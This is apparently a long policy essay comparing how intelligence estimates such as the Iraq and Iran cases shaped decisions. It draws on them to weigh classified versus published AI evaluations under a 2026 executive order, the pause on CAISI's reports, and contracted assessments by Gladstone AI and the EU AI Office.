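Britain's equivalent, the Joint Intelligence Committee, dates from 1936 and is part of the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. It includes the heads of the three main intelligence agencies and senior officials from policy departments such as the Foreign Office and the Ministry of Defence. A central staff drafts an assessment, specialists from across government debate it, and the committee agrees a text for ministers.

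Policy officials therefore help to settle the assessment, while the American agencies exclude them. Their involvement helps the committee choose useful questions and makes it harder for a department to dismiss an answer that its own official has approved. But the committee aims for one agreed view, so ministers are less likely than American readers to see which agency disagreed and why. Lamanna (2011) argues that the American agencies need more distance from policy officials as protection, because a more open and less centralised political system with larger organisations creates stronger incentives to politicise intelligence.

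The closer British arrangement did not prevent the same mistake over Iraq. The committee's chairman oversaw the dossier on Iraqi weapons that Tony Blair's government published in September 2002. John Chilcot's public inquiry concluded in 2016 that the government had presented its judgements about the threat with unjustified certainty.

### Why leaders may read an assessment and keep their own view

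The intelligence scholar Stephen Marrin argues that strategic analysis has little influence on American foreign policy because it duplicates work that policymakers do anyway. A secretary of state reads diplomatic cables, talks to foreign ministers and forms her own assessment. The analysts' paper is redundant if they agree with her, and she will usually prefer her own interpretation if they disagree.

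She may have good reasons for this. An article in War on the Rocks points out that the analyst is usually junior, anonymous and not responsible for what happens next, while the official may have known the foreign leader for years. According to the article, she is likely to appreciate help finding and organising data more than somebody else's judgement.

Robert Jervis, a political scientist at Columbia University, put more weight on what leaders need in order to lead. In a 2010 article summarised in the Wilson Quarterly's *The Limits of Intelligence*, he argued that leaders clash with analysts because presidents of every party have to act confidently in an ambiguous world. A president trying to win support for a policy has little use for a list of the ways it might fail. If Jervis is right, leaders and analysts would clash even under a president who didn't dislike complexity.

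When limited evidence fits several interpretations, leaders can also keep the one they started with and still feel that they have listened. Better analysis helps only a little, because the evidence remains unclear. Richard Betts's 1978 article *Analysis, War, and Decision* argued that the worst intelligence failures come mainly from leaders' psychology, and that leaders often hear correct estimates and dismiss them.

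These arguments are strongest for predictions. Brent Scowcroft, George H. W. Bush's national security adviser, said that decision-makers largely accept facts from intelligence, such as the number of Soviet missiles, but trust interpretations somewhat less and often treat predictions as just another opinion. An AI evaluator's report that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a simulated attack is much like the missile count. A warning that criminals will soon use K3 against hospitals is a prediction, and a minister may well think her own guess is as good.

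### The case for warnings and daily support

Best reports a view that intelligence agencies contribute most through specialised studies and short-term reports, based on information that nobody else has, which suggests that famous estimates may not be their most influential work. These studies and reports seldom lead to a new policy, but they can change how officials carry out an existing one. Marrin's argument applies poorly to them, since a secretary of state can't independently reproduce information such as a satellite photograph.

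American estimates of Soviet missile numbers are the best example. They gave officials an agreed set of figures for planning US forces and negotiating arms control treaties. In 1967 President Johnson said privately that before satellites showed how many missiles the Soviets had, "we were building things we didn't need to build." Officials used the estimates both conceptually and instrumentally for years, without any single dramatic decision resulting from them.

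Successful warnings also leave little evidence. In *Warning Intelligence*, Cynthia Grabo, a veteran American warning analyst, writes that it is usually impossible to prove that a forecast averted a disaster, and that an event that doesn't happen attracts no attention. Historians therefore have many surprise attacks like Pearl Harbor to study, but few cases where a timely warning prevented an attack. This is a good reason not to conclude from the famous failures that warnings are useless, but it doesn't show that many warnings succeeded.

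A review of prewar intelligence on Iraq more directly supports the importance of daily contact, though it criticizes that contact. The review concluded that daily briefings and other high-level contacts "undoubtedly influenced policy" in ways that the written analysis did not, as quoted in Government Executive's *CIA report offers fresh critiques of Iraq intelligence* (2005). It also suggested that the briefings may have included fewer caveats than the written analysis.

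Nobody knows how often classified intelligence changes decisions, because most of the papers are secret and no one has counted how often even the declassified ones changed what leaders already intended to do. FPRI's *Fixing the Facts or Missing the Mark* (2011) says that scholars have paid surprisingly little attention to relations between intelligence and policy. The best available evidence on estimates is the opinion of the same Iraq reviewers, four former intelligence officers and analysts, quoted by Best. They judged that, with few exceptions, estimates had not carried great weight with policymakers, who often used them to promote their own agendas. The reviewers were informed and had no obvious reason to belittle their old profession, but they gave an opinion rather than a count, and it doesn't cover the daily work.

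### Iraq, 2002: an estimate that arrived after the argument

On 26 August 2002 Vice President Dick Cheney said in a speech that there was "no doubt" that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction. The intelligence agencies had no current estimate covering all of Iraq's weapons programmes, and the administration hadn't asked for one. Senators on the intelligence committee requested one in September, with a vote on war approaching, and the agencies delivered it on 1 October after about four weeks' work. The House authorised the use of force on 10 October and the Senate early the next morning.

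The estimate ran to more than 90 pages, and few of the people who voted seem to have read it in full. The Washington Post reported in 2004 that no more than six senators and a handful of representatives had read past the five-page summary. When The Hill later asked senators who had been in office at the time, 22 said they had read the whole estimate. That is less than a quarter of the Senate, and senators had good reason to exaggerate by then. The committee said it had no record of who had read it, according to The Hill's *Few senators read Iraq NIE report*.

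*What Bush Was Told About Iraq* (Waas, 2006) reports that Bush received a one-page summary that briefly noted dissent from the State and Energy departments. They doubted a central piece of evidence, the claim that aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were for enriching uranium.

The public got a different document. On 4 October the CIA published a White Paper based on the estimate, and the Senate intelligence committee later concluded that it had exaggerated and distorted the evidence, as Priest (2004), in *Report Says CIA Distorted Iraq Data*, reported. The changes look small on the page:

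| Subject | Classified estimate | Public White Paper |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons programmes | "We judge that Iraq has continued" them | "Iraq has continued" them |
| Chemical weapons | Probably at least 100 metric tons, but "we have little specific information" | Probably a few hundred metric tons, without the admission |
| Aluminium tubes | Dissenting departments named | "Some" specialists disagree |

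Removing "we judge" presented an opinion as a fact. Leaving out the departments' names mattered because the Energy Department employs the government's experts on uranium centrifuges, so its doubts deserved more weight than "some" suggests. Outsiders couldn't compare the texts before the war. The CIA released the key judgements in July 2003, and a year later the National Security Archive (2004), a research group that had requested the full estimate, received 93 pages, only 14 of which had any text.

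Investigators then found that the classified version was badly wrong too. The WMD Commission, a bipartisan panel that Bush appointed, reported that postwar searches had found no sign that Iraq had tried to rebuild its capacity to make nuclear weapons after 1991, no stocks of biological agents and no substantial chemical stocks. The Senate committee concluded in 2004 that most of the key judgements were overstated or unsupported by the underlying reporting.

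Recording dissent in footnotes did little to help because, as far as Best could establish, nobody in the intelligence agencies argued that Iraq had almost no banned weapons. The agencies did disagree about the tubes and about how far the nuclear programme had got.

The administration's use of the estimate was symbolic, because it had taken its position before anyone asked for the estimate. The use in Congress is harder to classify. Treverton writes that the White Paper became a central argument aimed at reluctant Democrats, and the war resolution repeated several of the agencies' claims about weapons. If the White Paper won over some of those Democrats, its use was instrumental. But the resolution also cited Iraq's defiance of the United Nations and its support for terrorism, and there is no record of how anyone would have voted without the estimate. Earlier intelligence probably had more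 effect than the estimate, which mostly repeated it. After a decade of such reports, almost everyone in Washington believed Iraq had the weapons, a damaging form of conceptual use.

*Issues for the US Intelligence Community* (Kerr, Wolfe and colleagues, 2005) reports that the agencies accurately forecast how Iraq's ethnic and tribal groups would react after Saddam fell. This political analysis had little or no impact on policy, although officials accepted the agencies' technical analysis, which was wrong.

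Kerr and colleagues think officials deferred to the agencies on weapons because the agencies' secret information and technical skill seemed to give them unique expertise. (Psychologists have tested whether secrecy itself makes people trust a finding.) Marrin's argument holds for Iraqi politics, because anyone can have an opinion on that subject. A simpler explanation is that officials accepted the analysis that suited them and ignored the rest. We can't tell from the Iraq case which explanation is right, because the technical analysis was also what officials wanted to hear.

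### Iran, 2007: a secret finding made public

The estimate on Iran's nuclear programme is a better test, because its main technical finding was unwelcome. In late 2006, the National Intelligence Council decided to write it, and Congress, where some members feared a war with Iran, also required one by law. A nearly finished draft in June 2007 confirmed the agencies' 2005 judgement that Iran was determined to get nuclear weapons. New intelligence then arrived, and the drafters spent months checking whether Iran had planted it. They also added an annex of other possible explanations. The final text had 140 pages and about 1,500 source notes.

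The heads of the agencies met on 27 November and began by deciding not to publish any of the estimate. They put the biggest change first, a judgement "with high confidence" that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in the autumn of 2003. A footnote defined the programme as designing a weapon and enriching uranium in secret. It excluded the enrichment that Iran carried out openly and described as civilian, which was continuing and was the target of the UN's sanctions.

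The intended readers already knew that producing the uranium is the slow part of building a bomb. For them, the estimate was mildly encouraging. The agencies hadn't changed their view of when Iran could have enough material, and they thought international pressure had caused the halt, which suggested more pressure might work.

Bush then overruled the plan to keep the new judgements secret. He expected them to leak anyway, and because the 2005 judgement was already public, he thought members of Congress would compare the two and accuse him of hiding the change. The government released the key judgements on 3 December, almost unaltered. Bush's national security adviser, Stephen Hadley, told Treverton that he couldn't rewrite them because Congress would have noticed differences from the classified text and suspected manipulation, as with the White Paper. Hadley thought they would have been very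 different if the agencies had written them for the public from the start.

Newspapers and politicians focused on the first clause. Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, called the estimate a great victory. *A December Surprise on Iran Intelligence* (Bruno, 2007) noted that an American diplomat had been seeking Chinese and European support for a third round of sanctions that same week. Bush later wrote that momentum for the sanctions faded. His critics at home used the finding as proof that he had exaggerated the threat, while his supporters accused the intelligence agencies of trying to make policy.

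The estimate did only limited damage to sanctions, since the Security Council adopted a third round the following March. The effect on military plans may have been greater. In his memoirs, Bush asked how he could have explained bombing the nuclear sites of a country that his own agencies said had no active weapons programme. If that stopped him, the estimate had instrumental use of the most consequential kind. But nobody has shown that he would otherwise have attacked. He may not have wanted to, and the estimate gave him a convenient reason not to.

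Ahmadinejad and Bush's domestic critics used the estimate symbolically. Officials who read the whole text probably used it conceptually, because it portrayed Iran's leaders as people who weigh costs and can be influenced. Publication gave the symbolic use most of its force and made the finding much harder to ignore in private. The case also counts against the idea that leaders accept technical intelligence only when it suits them. Bush disliked the result and wondered in print why the agencies had written it that way, yet he didn't replace it with his own judgement.

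The main finding held up, and intelligence chiefs repeated it through early 2012. Treverton criticises how the agencies presented it. They had narrowed the question to weapons work, while policymakers wanted to know how worried they should be about everything Iran was doing. He recommends that analysts writing future estimates assume the key judgements will become public and supply the missing context. In 2007 that would have meant saying, right next to the finding about the halt, that Iran was still enriching uranium, so that reporters would see both.

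## What changes when an evaluation is classified instead of published?

Classifying an AI evaluation limits who can read it, check it and act on it, but it may also make the few people who do read it trust it more. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a classified process for testing how well AI models can hack, and officials told CAISI to stop publishing its reports.

### Does secrecy itself persuade?

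*The Secrecy Heuristic* (Travers, Van Boven and Judd, 2013) reports three experiments on whether people think information is better when they believe it is secret.

An article from that June, *how secrecy can distort data* (2013), describes the first two. In the first, 97 Americans recruited online played a State Department adviser deciding whether the United States should support four foreign politicians. The researchers gave them one good fact and one bad fact about each politician, telling some participants that the bad fact was classified and the good one public, and telling the others the reverse. On a scale from 1 (strongly against supporting the politician) to 5 (strongly in favour), the average was 3.01 when the good fact was secret and 2.53 when the bad one was. Changing which fact was labelled secret therefore moved the average recommendation from neutral to mildly negative.

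In the second experiment, 56 students at the University of Colorado read two real policy papers from 1995 about a sale of fighter jets from Belarus to Peru. The State Department wrote one and the National Security Council wrote the other, and they argued different sides. The researchers presented one of the two as formerly secret. Students rated the quality of the Council's paper at an average of 8 out of 11 when they thought it had been secret, and 6.89 when they thought it had always been public. Across both papers, the gap was smaller, 7.46 against 6.93, according to Richey (2013), in *Do Intel Analysts Believe Info Is Good Just Because It's Secret?*.

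If the two groups of students were about the same size, these averages imply that the State Department's paper scored about 6.9 when labeled secret and 7.0 when labeled public, so the secret label would have helped only the Council's paper. With 56 students this could easily be chance, but people may also be more impressed by secrets from some offices than from others. If so, a secret label might help an NSA test more than a Commerce Department one.

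In The New York Times' *Do You Wanna Know a Secret?*, the researchers describe their third experiment, which used a real 1978 National Security Council memo about selling fighter jets to Taiwan. Participants who believed the memo had been secret thought it was more accurate and useful, and that the Council's decisions based on it were wiser. A leader who says a decision rests on secret evidence may therefore get extra credit for the decision.

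These people weren't obviously making a mistake. Dick Heuer, a former CIA officer known for his work on analysts' mental errors, objected in the comments under Richey's article that nobody had shown secret reports to be less accurate than newspaper ones. Another commenter replied that the experiments had used the same information with different labels, so the label alone had changed people's judgement. Both are right. Trusting secret information is sensible if secrecy usually means the writer had access to something others lacked, but not if officials classify things out of habit.

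Whether a classified AI evaluation contains new information depends on the model. The government can test an unreleased American model that outsiders can't access, so a classified report on it contains something new. But anyone with enough computing power can download Kimi K3 and repeat CAISI's tests, and classifying the results would not indicate anything about their quality.

The first two experiments did not select participants for experience with classified papers, and people who read such papers every day may react differently. One piece of testimony, from the Moynihan Commission's review of American government secrecy in the 1990s, suggests that they too favour secrets. The commission wrote that in a culture of secrecy "that which is not secret is easily disregarded or dismissed" (quoted in History News Network's *The Strange Politics of ‘Classified’ Information*). If so, an official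 who brings a public CAISI report to a meeting is at a disadvantage to one who brings a classified paper with the same scores. As The Dish's *Our Secret Bias* (2013) points out, this likely gives officials who want people to believe their work a reason to keep it secret.

The effect is modest, though. Half a point on an 11-point scale might sway a minister who has no opinion yet, but it probably wouldn't persuade one to accept a finding that contradicts their public promises. The experiments also lend slight support to Kerr and colleagues' explanation of why officials deferred to the intelligence agencies on Iraqi weapons, but they don't settle it.

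People react differently when they can see that something is being kept from them. Nyhan (2021), a political scientist at Dartmouth College, worked with students there to test government documents meant to refute a conspiracy theory. Complete documents consistently reduced belief in the theory compared with a control group. Blacking out passages weakened or eliminated this effect, whether or not readers were prone to conspiracy theories.

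These results are compatible because the Colorado students could read the whole of a once-secret paper, while Nyhan's participants could see that part of theirs was still hidden. A cleared official reading a classified AI evaluation is more like the students, but a member of the public reading a blacked-out version is more like Nyhan's participants and may trust it less than a complete report with the same facts.

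### What each form allows

| | Published evaluation | Classified evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Who may read it | Anyone | People with a clearance and a work reason to see it |
| How fast it circulates | Waits for clearance, then reaches everyone at once | Can reach cleared readers within hours, but others only if someone writes a less secret version |
| Who can check the method | Any expert, as far as the report describes it | Other cleared specialists |
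| Dangerous detail, such as a working attack | Has to stay out | Can go in |
| Whether people outside government can act | Yes | Only if an agency warns them |
| How easily a leader can ignore it unseen | With difficulty, since reporters and legislators can ask about it | Easily, unless it leaks or a congressional committee asks |

The row on checking may matter more for AI than for most intelligence subjects. The people best able to correct an agency's mistake about a foreign missile mostly work for the government and have clearances, but many of the people best able to find a flaw in an AI test work at universities or AI companies and lack clearances.

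Publishing an evaluation doesn't guarantee that outsiders can check it properly either. An evaluator can publish a score without the questions, the number of attempts or the time limit, which leaves outsiders able to do little more than decide whether to believe it.

The last row is the hardest to judge from outside, because outsiders can't see when a leader ignores a secret report. Remler's account of the R1 results suggests that an unpublished evaluation can sit in a department for months even when it isn't classified. Publication can also hurt a leader unfairly. Bush had reasons to be less reassured than the public by the 2007 estimate on Iran, but once it was published he had to argue against its first sentence.

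### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA until 1 August to set up a "classified benchmarking process" for AI models' advanced cyber capabilities.

The process also has to settle how capable a model must be before the government calls it a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes that determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA's director and others from the Pentagon. The order then tells the agencies to design a voluntary arrangement with developers, which would work roughly like this:

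1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a covered frontier model.
2. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners who get the model early, partly so that they can use it to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

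An earlier draft had a 90-day window. According to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), Trump rejected that draft over concerns that it would stifle innovation, and media reports credited his former AI adviser David Sacks with persuading him to hold off. By its own terms, the order creates no licence or permit for releasing a model.

The order lists Commerce, through NIST's director, among those to consult, along with the White House chief of staff and the science adviser. It doesn't name CAISI. The three agencies may coordinate with others "as appropriate", so they could ask CAISI to run tests, but they don't have to.

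The order is vague about what developers will learn. It says the agencies should share the assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", and the next sentence gives "such a determination" to the NSA's director. In his letter to the White House, Budd (2026) took this to mean that the director decides when to share results. But the phrase more naturally refers to the decision about which models are covered, in which case the order doesn't say who decides on sharing.

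On either reading, a developer could hand over an unreleased model for a month and get back only a label. Developers have some leverage, because participation is voluntary and a company that learns nothing from it has less reason to take part again. It is unclear how much leverage this gives them. The Brennan Center notes that companies also know they could face legal and financial trouble if they go ahead without the government's approval. It cites the Pentagon's February 2026 decision to declare Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop contract limits on how the military could use its models. A federal judge later found the designation unconstitutional.

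Other parts of the order give officials more ways to act on secret findings than they had with CAISI's public reports. CISA is to issue Binding Operational Directives, which civilian federal agencies must obey. The Treasury is to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators to find software flaws and distribute patches. A classified test might show, for example, that a new model can exploit a common email server. CISA could then order agencies to patch the server, and the clearinghouse could send the patch to hospitals, without telling anyone what the model did. For this kind of finding, the classified route could well be more effective than publication, but only if a patch exists and CISA still has enough staff to follow up.

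The order also leaves open what happens if the testers haven't finished after 30 days or disagree with the developer. The Brennan Center reads it as letting the developer release the model anyway. But the government can also restrict access to models through other powers. Ten days after Trump signed the order, and before the new process could have started, a Commerce bureau used export controls to make Anthropic suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its models. According to the Brennan Center, the bureau apparently acted because another company had told it about a way around the models' safeguards. The finding was never laid out in public, so outsiders couldn't judge whether it justified the ban.

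### The halt on CAISI's reports

The Wall Street Journal broke the news of the pause on 9 June, a week after the order, and linked the instruction to growing concern that advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. But the White House statement that Gizmodo quotes from the Journal says only that Trump's AI plans involve the whole government and that many agencies contribute.

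The Journal's sources also described a rivalry. They considered the order a victory for Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and for Cairncross, one of the officials behind the pause. Others in the administration complained that the order gave a new group work CAISI was already doing. Officials would have given the same instruction whether they worried about dangerous findings or wanted CAISI out of the way, so the pause could be a security measure, a way of settling who was in charge, or both.

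The security argument for classification is much stronger for some of CAISI's work than for the rest. A detailed report on how an unreleased model finds flaws in software could help attackers. It is hard to see how attackers would benefit from learning that DeepSeek's models repeat Chinese government claims, or that GPT-5-mini costs less to run. The classified process covers only hacking, so it provides no new channel for results on biology, propaganda or cost.

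Budd, a Republican, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios on 26 June, and his office published the letter four days later as *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). He supported the NSA's part in testing and agreed that some risks call for its expertise, but he objected to losing the public findings. He argued that other researchers build on them and that businesses use them to avoid unsafe Chinese models. He also thought CAISI had earned American developers' trust, and asked the White House to let it work alongside the NSA and publish "to the extent possible".

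Khanna, a Democrat, wrote to Lutnick on 13 August and was more hostile than Budd, who treated the pause as a well-meant policy that went too far. In the letter, published by the Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP, Khanna asked what specifically justified blocking CAISI's reports, why CAISI had removed documents about its testing agreements with companies, and whether it would test future Chinese models for propaganda. He also complained about CAISI's changes of leadership, and treated the pause as part of a wider failure to run the centre properly.

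CAISI's later actions are a better guide to the policy than the White House's statements about it. CAISI still published assessments in July and August, including the joint one with UK AISI, and all of them covered Chinese models (GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3). ABC News reported that it had stopped publishing assessments by November.

The June pause did not stop all publication, and the summer's reports suggest that officials were making exceptions for Chinese models. That would suit an administration that wanted to show American models were ahead. It would also make sense on security grounds, because the Chinese models' weights were public or soon would be, so attackers could test the models themselves. But the joint assessment also included scores for leading American models with their safeguards off. If the government had thought it dangerous to publish any measure of those models' hacking ability,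 it would have had to remove those scores. It may have been worried only about unreleased models, or about disclosing methods.

The lack of propaganda results, which Khanna complained about, is harder to explain by security, since such results would contain nothing an attacker could use. But CAISI may not have run those tests. The joint assessment was a quick study of one subject, and the evaluators may have been short of time. Khanna seems to have allowed for this, because he asked Lutnick whether CAISI would *test* for propaganda in future.

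### The unreleased testing framework

The White House finalised the voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News (2026). Withholding the framework differs from withholding a test result, because the framework sets the terms on which developers hand over their models, and outsiders cannot make sense of a result without knowing those terms.

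There is a fair argument for keeping the threshold and the tests secret. If they were public, developers might aim just below the score that makes a model "covered", and a foreign intelligence service could learn which hacking skills the NSA considers alarming. The argument doesn't apply to who decides whether a developer sees its own results, how the government protects a company's secrets, or what happens when the 30 days are over. The order had already published the outline of the arrangement, so most of what remained would have been administrative details like these.

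Developers that take part will presumably learn the terms privately, but companies that buy AI models won't. If a supplier tells a hospital that its model "went through government testing", the hospital can't find out whether the NSA spent a month trying to hack a network with it or someone just filled in a form. A smaller developer deciding whether to volunteer has the same problem.

### When secrecy helps

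The best argument for classifying an evaluation is that evaluators can then put everything they know in one document, including the working attack and intelligence about real attackers. A public report that omits these details may be too vague to act on. For example, a security agency preparing for an attack needs to know how it works far more than how often it succeeded in testing.

Secrecy can also preserve an advantage. In the Federation of American Scientists' *An Argument for Open Source Intelligence Secrecy*, intelligence scholar Jennifer Sims makes this case about analysis based on public information. In her view, such work is worth doing if it gives policymakers a competitive edge, and "edges disappear if you give them away". The same argument applies to AI evaluations, because the developer of a Chinese model can learn what to work on next from a published finding that the model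 fails at a particular kind of attack.

But Sims also argues that intelligence agencies should do only the work that has to be secret, and that the rest should be unclassified and funded outside them. By that standard, the NSA should run a test built on its own hacking methods, and a civilian body like CAISI should compare what two models cost.

Almost any AI test benefits from a narrower form of secrecy, in which evaluators keep the questions private. If they publish the questions, developers may train models on them, deliberately or by accident, and later scores will overstate what those models can do. This risk is not a reason to hide the scores. In its 2025 DeepSeek report, CAISI published scores from its private benchmarks without releasing the questions.

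Advisers may also be more honest with those in power when they can speak privately, as War on the Rocks' *The Blessings of Secrecy* argues. Gabbard's dismissal of the National Intelligence Council's leaders in 2025 gives this some support, since it came soon after their unwelcome finding on Venezuela became public. She would at least have had less reason to dismiss them if the memo had stayed secret. A minister who receives bad news privately can also change course without admitting a mistake, which makes it easier to listen.

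The same privacy also makes it easier for leaders to ignore an evaluation. Whether secrecy increases uptake overall depends on how often embarrassment keeps leaders from following good advice, and how often they would ignore it if nobody could see. No study has measured either for AI evaluations.

### When publication helps

Most of the people who can reduce the harm from an AI model have no security clearance. They run hospital networks, write email software, approve a bank's purchases or teach staff to recognise phishing. An agency can warn them, but first it has to know who they are and decide what they need. With a public report, they can find the information themselves. This was Budd's main point about businesses and Chinese models.

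The argument for publishing is especially strong when a model's weights are public. A criminal who wants to know whether Kimi K3 can break into a small company's network can download it and try, so keeping the government's findings secret mainly keeps them from the company. Secrecy is easier to justify for a closed model that nobody outside the developer has used, because a report could tell attackers about an ability they hadn't found. Under a rule based on this difference, CAISI would publish evaluations of downloadable models by default and withhold details about unreleased ones until the developer had fixed the problem. CAISI's output in July and August 2026 roughly matched such a rule, though nobody in the administration is known to have stated it.

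Publication also exposes mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Secrecy and Error Correction in Open Source Intel* argues that agencies lose opportunities to find and correct errors in unclassified intelligence reports when they restrict access to them. CAISI's staff noticed the leaked Cybench solution, but an outsider is more likely to catch an error caused by an assumption the whole team shares, such as an unquestioned time limit.

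Classified assessments have critics too, but those critics can argue only with other cleared officials, as happened to the Energy Department specialists who doubted that Iraq's aluminium tubes were meant for centrifuges. If the debate had been public, any centrifuge engineer could have joined it. That might not have changed the decision to go to war, but it would have made the claim much harder to repeat unchallenged.

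Publishing an evaluation lets readers misuse it. Lutnick's claims about "foreign AI" accompanied the DeepSeek results from the start, but readers could check them against the published numbers. Officials can exaggerate a classified report in the same way, and nobody without access to the report can check what they say.

### A public summary with a secret annex

Many evaluations could have both a public summary and a secret annex. The summary would report what the evaluators tested, how often the model succeeded and how sure they are. The annex would contain the prompts, the working attacks and any intelligence about who might use them. For K3, the public part could be roughly the joint assessment that appeared in July. Remler's proposal for rapid assessments of Chinese models is a version of this approach with deadlines.

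Governments have released secret judgements before without releasing the evidence for them. NATO StratCom COE's *Intelligence and Strategic Communication* (2025), a study by a NATO-accredited research centre in Latvia, describes a trend towards disclosure and treats the American and British releases around Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine as a main case. Before the invasion, both governments said publicly that Russia was preparing to attack, while protecting their sources. Doubtful foreign governments could check the claim against commercial satellite photographs of troop movements. Similarly, a summary of a classified AI test is more useful if outsiders can check it against other evidence, such as a public benchmark they can run themselves.

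The main danger is that someone will publish only the convenient results. *Spinning Secrets*, Dudding's legal study with cases from three presidencies, calls this selective declassification. A president releases the documents that fit his account and keeps the conflicting ones secret. Each released document may be accurate, but the public still gets a false picture. An AI institute could do the same by publishing every test in which American models beat Chinese ones and classifying the others as sensitive.

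A fixed rule would make it harder to publish selectively. If the institute had to publish a summary of the same length for every model of a certain kind, whatever the result, people would notice if one were missing. The rule would need to list the permitted reasons for delay, because a phrase like "as appropriate" would allow nearly any delay.

The summary can also diverge from the classified annex, as the White Paper on Iraq did from the classified estimate. The evaluators who ran the tests should therefore write both, starting with the summary so that it isn't just the annex with the awkward parts removed. A cleared outsider, such as an inspector general or the staff of a congressional committee in the United States, could then compare the two and state publicly whether the summary is fair. A joint report offers some of the same protection because UK AISI would have to agree to any change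 the US government wanted, although the British government may have its own reasons to accept it.

Nyhan's experiments suggest that if the public version is the secret one with black bars over it, many readers will probably discount the parts they can read. A complete summary that openly mentions an annex may do better, but nobody seems to have tested that, and some readers will be suspicious of any annex they can't see. Researchers could test this inexpensively by giving people the same K3 findings as a full report, as a blacked-out report and as a summary with an annex, then asking how much they trust the findings and what they would do about them. Including some purchasing officers and ministers' advisers would show whether the people who have to act respond like everyone else.

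## Does it matter who commissions an evaluation, and on what terms?

Whether outsiders ever see an evaluation often depends on terms agreed before testing began. People use "government evaluations" for the results of two different arrangements, which makes them easy to confuse. In one, a government pays an outside organisation to assess AI, but this doesn't give the government any new access to a company's models. In the other, a developer agrees to let a government body test its model itself, but only for as long as the developer allows access.

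In autumn 2026 American developers added a third arrangement by inviting outside evaluators into their own offices.

| | Government hires a contractor | Developer lets a government test | Developer hosts an evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the question | The office that pays | The government body | Evaluator and developer negotiate it |
| Who controls access to the model | The developer, unless a law requires access | The developer | The developer |
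| Who sees the draft | The office that pays | The government, and sometimes the developer | The developer, at least to look for confidential material |
| Who may publish | Whoever the contract allows | The government, within the agreement | The evaluator, with or without the developer's approval |
| Who can end it | Usually the government | Either side | Either side |

### Gladstone AI's report for the State Department

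In October 2022 the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, which works on nuclear, chemical and biological risks, invited bids for a report on advanced AI. It wanted help deciding whether to add AI to the risks it monitors. Gladstone AI, a four-person company that briefs officials on AI, won the $250,000 contract, according to Time's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*.

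The bureau set the question, but Gladstone had helped persuade it to do so before winning the contract. Two of Gladstone's founders, the brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris, told Time that they had been briefing officials since 2021. Many officials agreed that the risks were serious but said another team was responsible. The brothers found the bureau in late 2021, and it invited bids after further briefings. This is common enough in consulting, but it means the contract isn't evidence that the State Department had become worried on its own.

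Gladstone relied mainly on conversations. Over 13 months its team spoke to more than 200 people in the American, British and Canadian governments, AI and cloud companies, and safety organisations, according to *Defense in Depth* by Harris, Harris and Beall (2024). None of these people had to talk to the team. The team also asked experts at leading developers to estimate privately the chance that an AI incident would have "global and irreversible effects" in 2024. Their answers ranged from 4% to 20%, according to Egan's CNN article *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must intervene*. Gladstone warned that the estimates were informal and probably biased. No such incident happened in 2024, which was the likely outcome even on the highest estimate.

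The 247-page report reached the department on 26 February 2024, and its recommendations went far beyond monitoring. Gladstone wanted Congress to create an agency to license the most advanced models, and to outlaw training any model with more than a set amount of computing power. Its example limit was just above what developers had used for GPT-4. It urged officials to consider banning the publication of powerful models' weights, possibly with prison sentences for violations. It also proposed tighter chip controls, liability rules, funding for safety research and an international AI agency.

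Greg Allen, an AI policy expert at the think tank CSIS, told Time that the government was "extremely unlikely" to adopt the computing limit. The government has not adopted that limit, the licensing agency or the ban on open weights. It did later tighten some controls on chips, but the policy of restricting them dates from October 2022, before Gladstone started work.

The first page of the report carries a disclaimer that its views are not those of the State Department or the US government. A department official repeated this to CNN, and a White House spokesperson responded to the report by praising President Biden's existing executive order on AI. Such disclaimers are routine on contracted research, so this one doesn't show that the department disliked the advice. But it let the department distance itself from the report without answering any of Gladstone's arguments. The department also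 didn't reply when Time asked whether the bureau had decided to monitor AI, the decision the report was supposed to inform. It is therefore unclear whether the report had any instrumental use.

Outside opinion was mixed. David Bader, who directs a data science institute in New Jersey, saw "a lot of hype" but also "a lot of real-world threats" (TheStreet, *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report*, 2024). Mark Beall, one of the report's three authors, had left Gladstone and launched a political fundraising group for AI safety on the day the report came out. That gave sceptics a reason to treat the report as campaigning.

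Gladstone went on to write a policy guide for Congress and hold briefings about it. In a Gladstone AI press release, Steve Bunnell, a former senior adviser at Homeland Security, credited the company with bringing that department's leaders "up to speed" well before ChatGPT came out. A testimonial in a company's press release is weak evidence, but Bunnell was describing conceptual use, and he credited briefings that Gladstone gave before it had written the report.

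### The European Commission's contractors

The EU's AI Office has bought a longer service, which it can combine with its own legal powers. The contracts are worth €9.08 million in total, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*, and bids were due in August 2025. Five of the six parts each cover one kind of risk: weapons of mass destruction, hacking, loss of control, harmful manipulation and "sociotechnical" risks. The sixth is for software to test AI agents. The average is about €1.5 million a part, which isn't much for roughly three years of specialist work.

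The tender notice, the European Commission's *Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, sets out what contractors on the five risks have to do:

1. Hold workshops with the AI Office on how a model could cause harm and which test results should cause concern.
2. Build new tests and adapt public ones.
3. Write a standard procedure and a template for reporting results.
4. Run harder evaluations on request, such as uplift studies, which compare how well people do a dangerous task with and without AI.
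5. Brief the Office regularly on new models and incidents.

The new tests will be "private to the Commission". This keeps developers from training on them, but it also keeps outside experts from finding their flaws. The notice contains no commitment to publish the results.

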